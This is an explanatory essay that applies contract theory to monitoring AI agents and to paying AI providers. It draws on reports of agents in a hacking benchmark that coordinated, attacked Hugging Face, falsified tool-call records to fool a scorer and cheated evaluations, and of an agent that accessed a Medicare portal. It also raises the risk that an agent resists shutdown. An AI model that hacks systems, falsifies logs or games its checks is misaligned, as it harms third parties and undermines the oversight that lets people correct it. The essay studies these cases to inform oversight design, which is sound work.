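Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a billing program without opening the customer database. The log is as good as watching the agent if opening the database always leaves an entry, the agent can't remove or change that entry, nothing the agent is allowed to do leaves a similar one, and someone reads it in time to respond. The entry is then an outcome that only disobedience can produce, so the company can use a forcing contract.

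These conditions rarely hold perfectly. Suppose that 90% of forbidden acts leave an entry, 90% of those entries stay intact, a reader would recognise 90% of the intact ones, and somebody reads 90% of the log in time. The company then catches 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of forbidden acts, and a penalty of 1.6 is enough to deter an act worth 1 to the agent. But this assumes that the gaps are random. If the agent knows where they are, it can choose only forbidden acts that leave no entry, and no penalty will deter it.

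### What logs usually contain

Most logs record an agent's messages, final outputs and tool calls (the commands it uses to act on other software). Some also include its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Logs don't usually record the purpose of an action, how much care the agent took, or the model's internal computation in a form people can read.

A log can prove that an agent ran a program's tests and received a warning, but not that it properly considered the warning before carrying on. The repairman's service sheet has the same limits. It can show that he opened the casing at ten and closed it at eleven, but not how well he tightened the bolts.

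### What the Hugging Face records missed

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what three outside researchers learned from the records in six days at OpenAI.

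The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They drew 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were incomplete, partly because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent entries.

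This check starts from messages on the board, so it misses activity that left no message there. METR found that agents had also communicated in other places, though probably much less. The records also cover little before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced a server after the agents' traffic caused an outage. The replacement erased the messages on an earlier board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then.

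A log can contain almost all of an agent's commands and still omit every forbidden one. Suppose it contains 99% of the commands, and one command in a thousand is forbidden. If the missing commands are random, the log should contain about 99% of the forbidden ones. But an agent that can choose which commands go unlogged could hide all the forbidden ones, because the missing 1% is ten times as many commands as it would need to hide.

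### Can the agent change the record?

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification would leave little to find. METR thinks large-scale falsification is unlikely, because if it were happening, METR would expect to see some cases more sophisticated than these tests but still detectable. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an imperfect search, since the automated sweep that found the 96 transcripts missed several other cases that METR came across by other means.

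Records are safest where agents can't access them. Some agents could edit log files inside their own working environments, but these weren't the transcripts METR read. The message board was less secure because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the board in any important way, but again couldn't rule it out.

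The agents tampered because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents didn't think their written reasoning would affect their score, and they showed no interest in falsifying it. METR suggests they may have left it alone because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it.

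### One score, several possible actions

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the software. A correct flag was therefore no longer proof that an agent had done what it was asked.

A score can be just as ambiguous when METR runs the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that later made up about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

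| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Even the lowest may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice still counts as success. A reader could not choose between the rows from the passes and fails alone, and needs the transcripts to tell which passes involved cheating.

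A transcript also can't always identify a forbidden act by itself, because the same command may be permitted in one task and not in another. METR warns that the exact wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. In the Hugging Face case, the original instructions clearly allowed the use of only the specified flaw. But the agents then received assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

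Impossible tasks can make the score more informative. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. If a developer knew which ones, a pass on any of them would prove that the agent had cheated, just as output below a cutoff can prove that a worker shirked. But impossible tasks also encourage cheating. According to METR, most agents that started looking for ways to cheat had a task they couldn't solve.

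### What written reasoning shows about motive

To find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. The model could assign several motives to each agent. It labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

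METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. But it says the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might seek another agent's records to learn how the scorer worked. METR also had no time to check the classifications in detail. The figures come from one model's reading of what other models had written, so they are weak evidence about what caused the behaviour.

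The evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules is much stronger. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical before carrying on. One reasoned that attacking external systems was "outside intended scope", but that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking them too.

An admission like this is stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose that agents who knowingly break a rule admit it in their logs 60% of the time, and agents who break it by mistake write the same thing 1% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely at first, an admission raises the probability that the agent knew to 98%, and the lack of one lowers it to 29%. If a later model admits to knowing violations only 10% of the time, and the 1% rate stays the same, an admission still raises the probability to 91%, but the lack of one barely lowers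 it, to 48%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newer model, is harder to monitor than Sol's, and stresses the need for audits that examine more than that reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol. Astra may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave as often as Sol while the monitor notices half as much of it. Other OpenAI tests point to better behaviour, but the flags alone don't show which explanation is right. METR had raised this difficulty in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and said that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults.

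Models may also start doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

A principal can penalise an act that the log proves without knowing the agent's motive. But she needs the motive to predict what the agent will do next, since a log covers only the circumstances that arose. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether the agent in an incident would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded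 both questions. METR also couldn't experiment on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Who reads the log, and when?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and press reports, states that the Australian government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The government's own systems had not detected the access either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

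So no one read the evidence for about two months. It could still show what the agent had done, but by then it was too late to stop the agent. If the access had helped the model score well in training, the reward would already have reinforced the behavior.

OpenAI said that its review had found "no evidence of patient records being accessed". This is reassuring only to the extent that such access would have left a trace. If access always leaves a trace, the absence of one proves that no access took place, but if it leaves one only half the time, the absence just halves the odds that records were accessed.

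After reading its records, OpenAI waited about four more weeks to give notice because it wanted to finish its investigation first. It later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the notice went to a public inbox and that the agency that received it did not tell Australia's signals intelligence agency until 15 September.

Continuous monitoring would shorten such delays. OpenAI says it now monitors the full record of Astra's internal activity and has extended automated monitoring to all outside use in which the model works with tools. The agents themselves are unlikely to alert anyone. In its transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none that did.

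Reading this much material is also expensive. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. People could read only a small part, so METR relied on agents running on Sol for most of the analysis, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. When an agent under investigation had described a malicious change in harmless-sounding terms, the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, since other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

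Outsiders also depend on the company that holds the logs, and how it handles them is itself a hidden action to the public. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admits it kept in mind that a company might not invite investigators back after a bad experience, though it stands by its findings.

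### Having evidence and using it

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to monitor an agent from how a principal uses the evidence. Capacity is how much the raw record reveals about what the agent did, what kind of agent it is and the state of the world. Use is the rule for turning that record into disclosures, rewards and future permissions.

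More capacity never hurts a principal who can ignore evidence without loss and commit in advance to a rule for using it, because she can always discard the extra detail and do what she would have done with a less detailed record. This doesn't mean she should disclose everything.

Tian proves this with a small example. A project is good or bad with equal probability, and monitoring reveals which. The agent gains x, a number between 0 and 1, from investing in a good project and loses 1 from investing in a bad one. The designer gets 1 whenever the agent invests. If she discloses everything, the agent invests only in good projects and she gets 1/2 on average. If she discloses nothing, the agent expects to lose by investing and never invests.

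The designer does better by recommending every good project and a share x of the bad ones. The agent then earns ½x − ½x = 0 on average, so it is just willing to follow her recommendations, and she gets (1 + x)/2. With x = 1/2, that is 0.75. No other policy earns her more. Suppose the agent invests in a share g of good projects and b of bad ones. It must not lose on average, so b can be at most xg, and the designer's payoff (g + b)/2 can be at most (1 + x)/2.

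The designer gains here by keeping the agent partly ignorant of the world, which gives little reason to leave a log unread. Tian's result on incentives is more relevant to logs. It shows that a principal can choose how to use evidence separately from her incentive scheme only if that choice doesn't change how much better or worse off the agent is when it disobeys. A log of actions will often fail this condition, because disobedience changes the entries and the principal's rule determines their consequences. The lenient pass mark described earlier, which considers only whether the total reaches the mark, is one case where limited use of the evidence is best.

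Written reasoning raises the same issue in training. A developer could penalise a model whenever it writes that it is cheating. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. The previous section's formula for a model trained to stay close to its original version illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the original model is honest in 80% of attempts, cheats and admits it in 15%, and cheats silently in 5%. The reward is 1 higher for cheating than for honest work, β is 1, and the penalty for an admission is 3.

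| Use of the written reasoning | Honest | Cheats and admits it | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Penalise admissions | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| Find the loophole and close it, so that cheating earns nothing extra | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The penalty reduces cheating from 40% of attempts to 16%, but silent cheating becomes more common, and the written reasoning reveals only about one case in eight, down from three in four. Closing the loophole leaves slightly more cheating in total than the penalty does, but most of it is still visible, and silent cheating occurs in 5% of attempts rather than 14%. A developer can close the loophole only if she recognises it from what the model writes, and she may find it quicker to penalise the admissions.

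## Can a buyer tell which model did the work, and how hard it worked?

A company that runs its own agents can read their logs, but a buyer who gets answers from an AI provider usually sees only the answers. The provider decides which model to run and how many tokens to use, so both choices are hidden actions. A bad answer could come from a cheaper model than the buyer ordered, or from an unlucky run of the correct model.

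### Why payment per token doesn't help

Suppose a buyer pays 10 per million tokens, which cost the provider 6 to produce with a large model and 2 with a small one. The provider earns 4 with the large model and 8 with the small one. If the buyer pays 20 instead, the provider earns 14 or 18, so it still gains 4 by using the small model. The payment depends on the amount of text and not on its quality, so it has the same weakness as a flat wage.

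*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The provider can send some of the notes to a cheaper model, knowing that the company will blame any poor summaries on the randomness of language models.

Sreenivas and Larson point out that payment per token also rewards long answers and needless reasoning about easy problems. A fixed price per answer has the opposite fault, because the provider saves money on every token it leaves out.

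### Paying by test result

In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) studied a buyer who outsources the training of a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. In their example, a hospital wants a classifier to help decide which patients to admit. The provider privately chooses how many labelled examples to train it on. The hospital then tests it on its own cases and pays according to how many it gets right.

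Suppose the provider can train cheaply, at a cost of c₁, or thoroughly, at a cost of c₂, and the hospital wants to keep its largest possible payment, B, as low as it can. Let f₁(j) and f₂(j) be the probabilities of j correct answers after cheap and thorough training. The best contract pays B for every result that is at least as likely after thorough training as after cheap training, and nothing otherwise. The payment is

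B = (c₂ − c₁) / D,

where D is the sum of f₂(j) − f₁(j) over the results that earn the payment. Statisticians call D the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Thorough training raises the provider's expected payment by Σⱼ (f₂(j) − f₁(j)) tⱼ. If every payment lies between 0 and B, this sum is largest when the hospital pays B for outcomes where f₂ exceeds f₁ and 0 for outcomes where f₂ is lower, and its maximum is BD. The provider will train thoroughly only if BD is at least c₂ − c₁. In the running example, D is 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 and the thorough service costs 1 more than the quick one, so the smallest B that works is 3, the same bonus the owner paid for a reward of 7.

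The same rule solves a problem in statistics. Someone who judges from j whether the training was thorough can wrongly accept cheap work or wrongly reject thorough work. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, for any given chance of accepting cheap work, a test that compares the likelihood ratio f₂(j)/f₁(j) with a cutoff has the lowest possible chance of rejecting thorough work. With a cutoff of 1, the test also minimises the sum of the two error probabilities, which is then 1 − D. The hospital's best contract pays exactly when this test accepts the work.

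A buyer who wants the lowest average payment needs a stricter cutoff. With two actions, as Dütting and colleagues explain, she should pay only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio. The difference can be large. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, cite test results for two older Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. If these are costs per task, and the provider has to pick one model for a whole batch before seeing any results, a buyer who wants Opus could offer any of these contracts:

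| Contract | Payment | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| One task, with payment for success | 173 | 105 |
| Seven tasks, with payment if at least four succeed | 579 | 60 |
| Seven tasks, with payment if all succeed | 6,020 | 27 |

Testing a single task leaves the provider a rent of 78, because Sonnet succeeds almost as often as Opus. Paying only when all seven tasks succeed removes the rent, but the buyer then pays 6,020 for about one batch in 32 and nothing for the others. If she can't commit to paying more than a few hundred, she has to accept a higher average price.

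The contract that pays for four successes out of seven also works only if the provider has just two options. If the provider could send a single task to Sonnet, it would do so, because it would save 19 and lose only about 17 in expected pay. Under the contract that requires seven successes, the same substitution would reduce its expected pay by 34.

With more than two actions, the best contract can be complicated. Even finding the cheapest contract that pays either a fixed sum or nothing is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But the 2023 paper also proves that a pass mark is best if better results are always stronger evidence of more training and extra spending has diminishing returns. In tests on real learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the amount of training data, a pass mark was optimal in more than 85% of cases.

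In one of these tests, two training methods both needed about 23,000 examples to reach 94% accuracy, yet one required a far larger payment than the other. The payment depends on how easily the buyer can tell full training from slightly less training, and that ease can differ between methods with the same cost and accuracy.

Setting the pass mark too high is much worse than setting it too low. Suppose the hospital expects 90% accuracy and demands 880 correct answers out of 1,000, but the best available training gives only 85%. The provider would pass less than once in 200 attempts even with that training, so it would do as little as possible. Saig and colleagues found this pattern when the buyer had to estimate the learning curve from a small sample. Underestimating the curve reduced accuracy gradually, but even a slight overestimate could lead the provider to use the smallest possible dataset.

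### When the buyer doesn't know the provider's costs

The 2024 paper on text generation drops the assumption that the buyer knows what each model costs to run. She knows only that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest alternative, and wants a contract that works for any costs within that limit. Suppose she pays B for a pass, and the best model passes with probability p and a cheaper one with probability q. The provider will use the best model if B(p − q) is at least b, so the lowest average payment is

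pB = b / (1 − q/p).

If there are several cheaper models, q is the highest pass rate among them. For Opus and Sonnet, q/p is 0.82, so the buyer pays about 5.5 times the difference in cost. For scores more detailed than pass or fail, Saig and colleagues prove that the same formula holds if q/p is the lowest ratio of wrongful to rightful acceptances that any test can achieve.

They tried this on Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for a buyer who wanted the largest. On two sets of programming problems, the buyer had to pay about 15% more when they didn't know the exact costs. The buyer had to pay more for the easier set because the three models' pass rates were closer together.

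For conversation, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and pay could never fall as the score rose. When the buyer didn't know the costs, the lowest average payment rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, again by 15%. The smallest maximum payment rose from $6.16 to $6.63. The paper reports this as a 1.7% increase, but the two amounts imply 7.6%. The contract with the smallest maximum payment had three pay levels: nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for the scores in between, and extra for the highest.

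These contracts assume that the buyer knows how each model would score on her own prompts, which benchmark results may not predict well. They also require that the provider not know which answers she will test, or it could use the large model only for those.

Testing also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheap first check, followed by a detailed evaluation only when the first result makes it worthwhile.

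### When the buyer can leave at any time

Many AI services have no fixed end date, and the customer can cancel at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that contracts that work for a fixed number of tasks can fail under these conditions.

Suppose the buyer pays for each success but wants only one proof of a theorem, so she leaves after the first success. The provider receives one payment, whichever model it uses. On average, it needs 1/0.61 attempts with Opus, at a total cost of 44, and two with Sonnet, at a total cost of 16. It therefore earns 28 more by using Sonnet, whatever the price per success. In general, the provider prefers the cheaper model whenever the ratio of the expensive model's cost per attempt to the cheaper model's exceeds the corresponding ratio of their success rates.

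Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails for a different reason. If the buyer leaves after the first failure, the run always ends in a failure and she never pays. A provider that expects this will use the cheaper model.

The provider doesn't know what rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave, so Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes the better model worthwhile under any such rule. They prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment is a scaled version of a running likelihood-ratio test, which multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the results so far. A success is 0.61/0.5 = 1.22 times as likely from Opus as from Sonnet, and a failure is 0.39/0.5 = 0.78 times as likely. If Sonnet does the work, the product stays the same on average from task to task, because ½ × 1.22 + ½ × 0.78 = 1. No rule for leaving within a fixed number of tasks can change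 that average, so the buyer's choice of when to leave can't make Sonnet's results look more like Opus's on average. If Opus does the work, the product grows by about 5% per task on average.

### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider can also run the right model but for too few tokens. In Sreenivas and Larson's analysis, an intermediary privately picks a model and a number of tokens, x, and gets a fixed share α of the result's value. The models are public, so both sides know what a token costs.

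With a single model, let the result be worth

v(1 − e^(−kx)),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off at v. A larger k means that fewer tokens are enough. (Sreenivas and Larson write v as the model's maximum accuracy multiplied by the value of a point of accuracy.) If each token costs c, the intermediary maximises

αv(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx.

It adds tokens until the last one earns exactly its cost, so αvk e^(−kx) = c. With τ = c/(vk), this becomes e^(−kx) = τ/α, or

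x = ln(α/τ) / k.

If α is τ or less, the intermediary spends no tokens at all. Above that level, the result is worth v(1 − τ/α), and the buyer keeps

(1 − α) v (1 − τ/α) = v(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

The derivative with respect to α is v(τ/α² − 1), which is zero at α = √τ. A higher share would buy more tokens, but the buyer would give up more than she gained. At the best share, she keeps v(1 − √τ)².

The first-best number of tokens maximises the value of the result minus the cost of the tokens. The intermediary would choose this number with a share of 1, and it yields a surplus of v(1 − τ + τ ln τ). The table gives the results as fractions of v.

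| τ | Best share | Buyer keeps | Intermediary keeps | Surplus lost | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.810 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.944 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.640 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.831 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.403 |

At τ = 0.04, the intermediary stops at 80% of the maximum quality, although 96% would be efficient. It spends exactly half the efficient number of tokens at every τ.

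The buyer could get the first-best outcome by selling the project to the intermediary for 0.831v, if the intermediary could pay that much. She may also have to pay to measure quality. A fixed measurement cost doesn't change the best share, but if it exceeds 0.64v, she is better off not hiring the intermediary.

### When does the intermediary use the better model?

Suppose the intermediary can also use a better model, with a higher v and a higher cost per token. If the better model has the higher τ, the intermediary uses it only when the intermediary's share is above some threshold θ. A threshold below 100% exists exactly when the better model also gives the higher first-best surplus, because an intermediary with a 100% share picks the model with the larger surplus. If the better model has the lower τ, the intermediary prefers it at every share that makes either model worth running.

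But the buyer may not want to pay a share as high as θ. Suppose the cheaper model has v = 1 and τ = 0.04, and the better one has v = 1.2 and τ = 0.08. The better model is the efficient choice, with a first-best surplus of 0.862 against 0.831, but the intermediary won't use it for less than about 78% of the value, which would leave the buyer with 0.24. She offers 20% instead, gets the cheaper model and keeps 0.64. If the better model had v = 2 and τ = 0.06, the intermediary would switch to it at about 12%. The buyer would then offer 24%, get the better model and keep 1.14.

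She can therefore often work out which model the intermediary uses without having to detect it. The results alone are a weaker guide. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to small public models answering competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Llama 3.2 1B levelled off at 50% accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B at 82%. An average of 60% over many questions would therefore point to the larger model. But an average of 45% could come from the smaller model with about 570 tokens per question or the larger one with about 345.

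### How much depends on the quality curve?

The square-root formula holds only for this exponential curve. So do the findings that the intermediary uses half the efficient number of tokens and that it earns exactly as much as the contract wastes. Suppose the result were instead worth vx/(x + h), where h is the number of tokens needed for half the maximum quality. This curve also levels off at v. With ch/v = 0.04, the best share is 25%, the intermediary uses 37.5% of the efficient number of tokens, and it earns 0.09v while the contract wastes 0.10v. On either curve, an intermediary with less than the full share uses fewer tokens than is efficient.

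Reasoning models may need hundreds of tokens before their accuracy rises above zero. Sreenivas and Larson add these initial tokens as a fixed cost, which raises the share at which a model becomes worth running. If two models need the same number of initial tokens and then improve at the same rate, the fixed cost also raises the threshold for switching to the more expensive one.

Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning algorithm act as the intermediary for 2,000 rounds. For the two Llama models, the algorithm switched at a share of 41%, close to the theory's prediction of 37%. Most other pairs were similarly close. The test favored the theory because they chose most of the costs so that a switch would occur and gave the algorithm inputs that matched the theory's formula. A simpler algorithm without those inputs showed similar trends but learned more slowly.

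They also gave the job to three larger language models, told them to maximise profit, and showed them a record of the last 20 rounds. All three used the better model more often as the share rose, but two used it too often at low shares, and all three used fewer tokens than they should have. This is some evidence that language models respond to contract terms when told to pursue profit.

### Contracts with an agent that stays

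A personal AI agent may keep its memory, accounts and permissions for months, so a principal can reward or penalize it later for past work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes that the agent earn computing power and tool permissions through verified results, and lose them after failures.

Its main theorem concerns an agent that would shirk in a single job. Suppose a success earns a bonus of 2. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time and costs the agent 1, while careless work succeeds half the time and costs nothing. Careful work is then worth 0.8 per job to the agent, and careless work is worth 1. According to the theorem, if the principal permanently stops all bonuses after one verified failure, the agent will work carefully as long as the weight δ it puts on the next job, relative to the present one, is at least (1 − 0.8)/1 = 0.2.

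This threshold is too low. The proof assumes that careless work always ends the bonuses and careful work never does, but under the contract they end when the work fails. A careful agent fails one time in ten, and a careless one keeps the bonuses half the time. The value of staying careful is V = 0.8/(1 − 0.9δ), and one careless job followed by careful work is worth 1 + 0.5δV. Careful work is better only if δ is at least 0.4. If the principal checked only half the results and doubled the bonus to compensate, the threshold would rise to 0.57, but the theorem's formula would still give 0.2.

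The paper's simulation can't show whether AI agents respond to such contracts, because a formula makes the simulated agent respond. Even so, removing the part of the system that rewards long service changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%. According to the paper, this is because the bonuses were already large enough to make effort worthwhile in a single job.

A separate experiment used two real language models on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. It succeeded on 87% of tasks with this message and 90% without it. Sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more tokens, and allowing one retry on any task, raised success to 100% at nearly five times the cost.

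That improvement came from extra capability and a second attempt. No model in the experiment kept or lost anything because of its earlier work, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent tries harder under a lasting contract. A proper test would vary how much an agent's future resources depend on its results, while giving it the same resources for the current job.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* also warns that an agent with a valuable future may learn to protect it, for example by resisting a shutdown. One safeguard in the paper is to let the principal wipe the agent's history and standing at any time. But an agent that expects this has less to gain from careful work, so the safeguard weakens the incentive the contract relies on.

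## What if another agent, or lack of ability, explains the outcome?

An action is easiest to infer from an outcome when one agent of known ability produced the outcome alone. If two agents shared the job, a poor result may be the other one's fault. If the principal doesn't know how able the agent is, the agent may have done its best and still produced a poor result. Both problems can arise even when luck plays no part in the outcome.

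### Why a team that shares its output works too little

Suppose two repairmen with efforts a₁ and a₂ together produce an output of a₁ + a₂. Repairman i's effort costs him aᵢ²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, because the last bit of effort then costs exactly what it produces. Output is 2, the two efforts cost 1 in total, and the surplus is 1.

A single repairman would be easy to control, since his output would show exactly how hard he worked. With two, an output of 1.5 shows that at least one of them worked too little, but not which one. If they split the output equally, each man gets only half of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, each man's effort costs 1/8, and the surplus falls to 0.75. Uneven shares make the surplus smaller still. With n equal partners, the team gets (2n − 1)/n² of the first-best surplus, which is 75% for two partners and 19% for ten.

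Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* proves that no sharing rule can get efficient effort from every member if the team always divides exactly what it produces. Suppose everyone supplies the efficient effort. Any member can work slightly less and lower output by a small amount ε, which saves him about ε in effort. Deterring him requires his pay to fall by at least about ε. Output doesn't show who worked less, so everyone's pay must fall by that much, or about nε in total for a team of n. But the team pays out everything it produces, so total pay falls by only ε.

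### Bringing in an outsider

An outsider can solve the problem by keeping the whole output whenever it misses a target. Suppose each repairman gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If his partner supplies an effort of 1, he can do the same and be left with 1/2, after subtracting 1/2 for his effort. With any less effort he gets no pay, so he can do no better than 0. Both men supply the efficient effort, and the outsider never collects anything. The partners could instead threaten to destroy the output themselves, but they would hardly want to do it.

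The scheme doesn't guarantee a good result. If one repairman stays at home, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn his pay of 1, so he stays at home too.

Noise weakens the scheme further. Suppose output also includes a random amount spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the target is 1, the lowest output that two hard workers can produce. If one repairman falls short by a small amount d, output misses the target with probability only d/2. His expected loss from forfeiting his pay of 1 is therefore d/2, which is less than the effort he saves. Deterring him would take a loss of 2, so each man must put down a deposit of 1 in addition to risking his share of the output.

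The outsider also profits when the team fails. In the version without noise, she could secretly offer one repairman 1.2 to put in an effort of 0.9. Output would be 1.9, of which she would keep 0.7 after paying the bribe. He would end up with about 0.8 instead of 0.5, and his partner would get nothing for his work.

A developer training several models doesn't need an outsider, because training rewards don't have to add up to the output. She can credit each model with the whole output, which gives each one the full incentive. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use the same freedom in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* when they assume that rewards for AI agents can cost nothing and have no upper limit. Holmström's theorem therefore applies more to agents paid from a shared output, such as companies dividing a fee, than to models in training. A shared reward still slows learning, because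 each model's score varies with what the others do.

### Teams of language models

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests the problem with a two-model game. Each model must choose from a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the model's teammate can find out which. Before the final choice, each model either answers a question of its own, worth 0.35, or looks up its teammate's unsafe option and can then post a warning. Looking it up reduces the model's payoff by k. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and each model gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

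If both models look up the hazard, each gets 0.65 − k, and if neither does, each gets 0.35, so the pair gains from checking when k is below 0.30. But a model whose teammate checks anyway gives up 0.35 + k to gain 0.50, so checking is in its own interest only when k is below 0.15. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both would be better off if both checked, but each does better by not checking.

Some models kept checking in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still checked 46% of the time at 0.30. Both behaved more as if they were maximising the pair's payoff than their own. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only 6% of the time at 0.15. Each figure comes from only 45 games.

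A second experiment replaced the teammate with a script and varied the model's share α of the team reward. Checking is then worthwhile for the model only if α is above 0.35 + k. Over nine values of k, the share at which Sol switched differed from this threshold by 0.013 on average. The average difference was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Opus.

But the small average error for Opus is misleading, because it also checked in 46% of the decisions where checking would cost it money, and Fable did so in 98% of them. Both had correctly worked out which choice paid more, and in their written explanations they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the teammate. So Fable looks selfless in this experiment but selfish in the full game, and a principal who predicted its behaviour from the payoffs would have been wrong in both.

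A team's failure also says little about the cause. With k at 0.10, these models produced the following results:

| Model | Checked | Passed the information on | Gave validly formatted answers | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 100% | 78% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 9% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 7% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

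The last three teams all scored zero. Fable seldom checked, Gemma usually checked but rarely passed on what it found, and Mistral could hardly follow the format. A larger reward for checking would not fix Gemma's main problem. Choosing valid actions at random did better than these teams, succeeding 12% of the time, because the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe and a model without this information tended to pick it.

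Success can be just as ambiguous. A program called GEPA rewrote the models' instructions to raise their scores and produced three sets for Opus. All three led to 100% team success, but Opus always checked with one set and almost never checked with the other two. Those two sets included the pattern in the game, which was to avoid the highest-value option and take the next one.

Skipping the check saved its cost, so it was efficient as long as the pattern held. When the experimenter made the hazard independent of the visible values, the two shortcuts succeeded 12.5% of the time, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, they always failed. The instructions that made Opus check still succeeded every time. An owner who wanted checks in case conditions changed couldn't have used the original results to tell the three apart.

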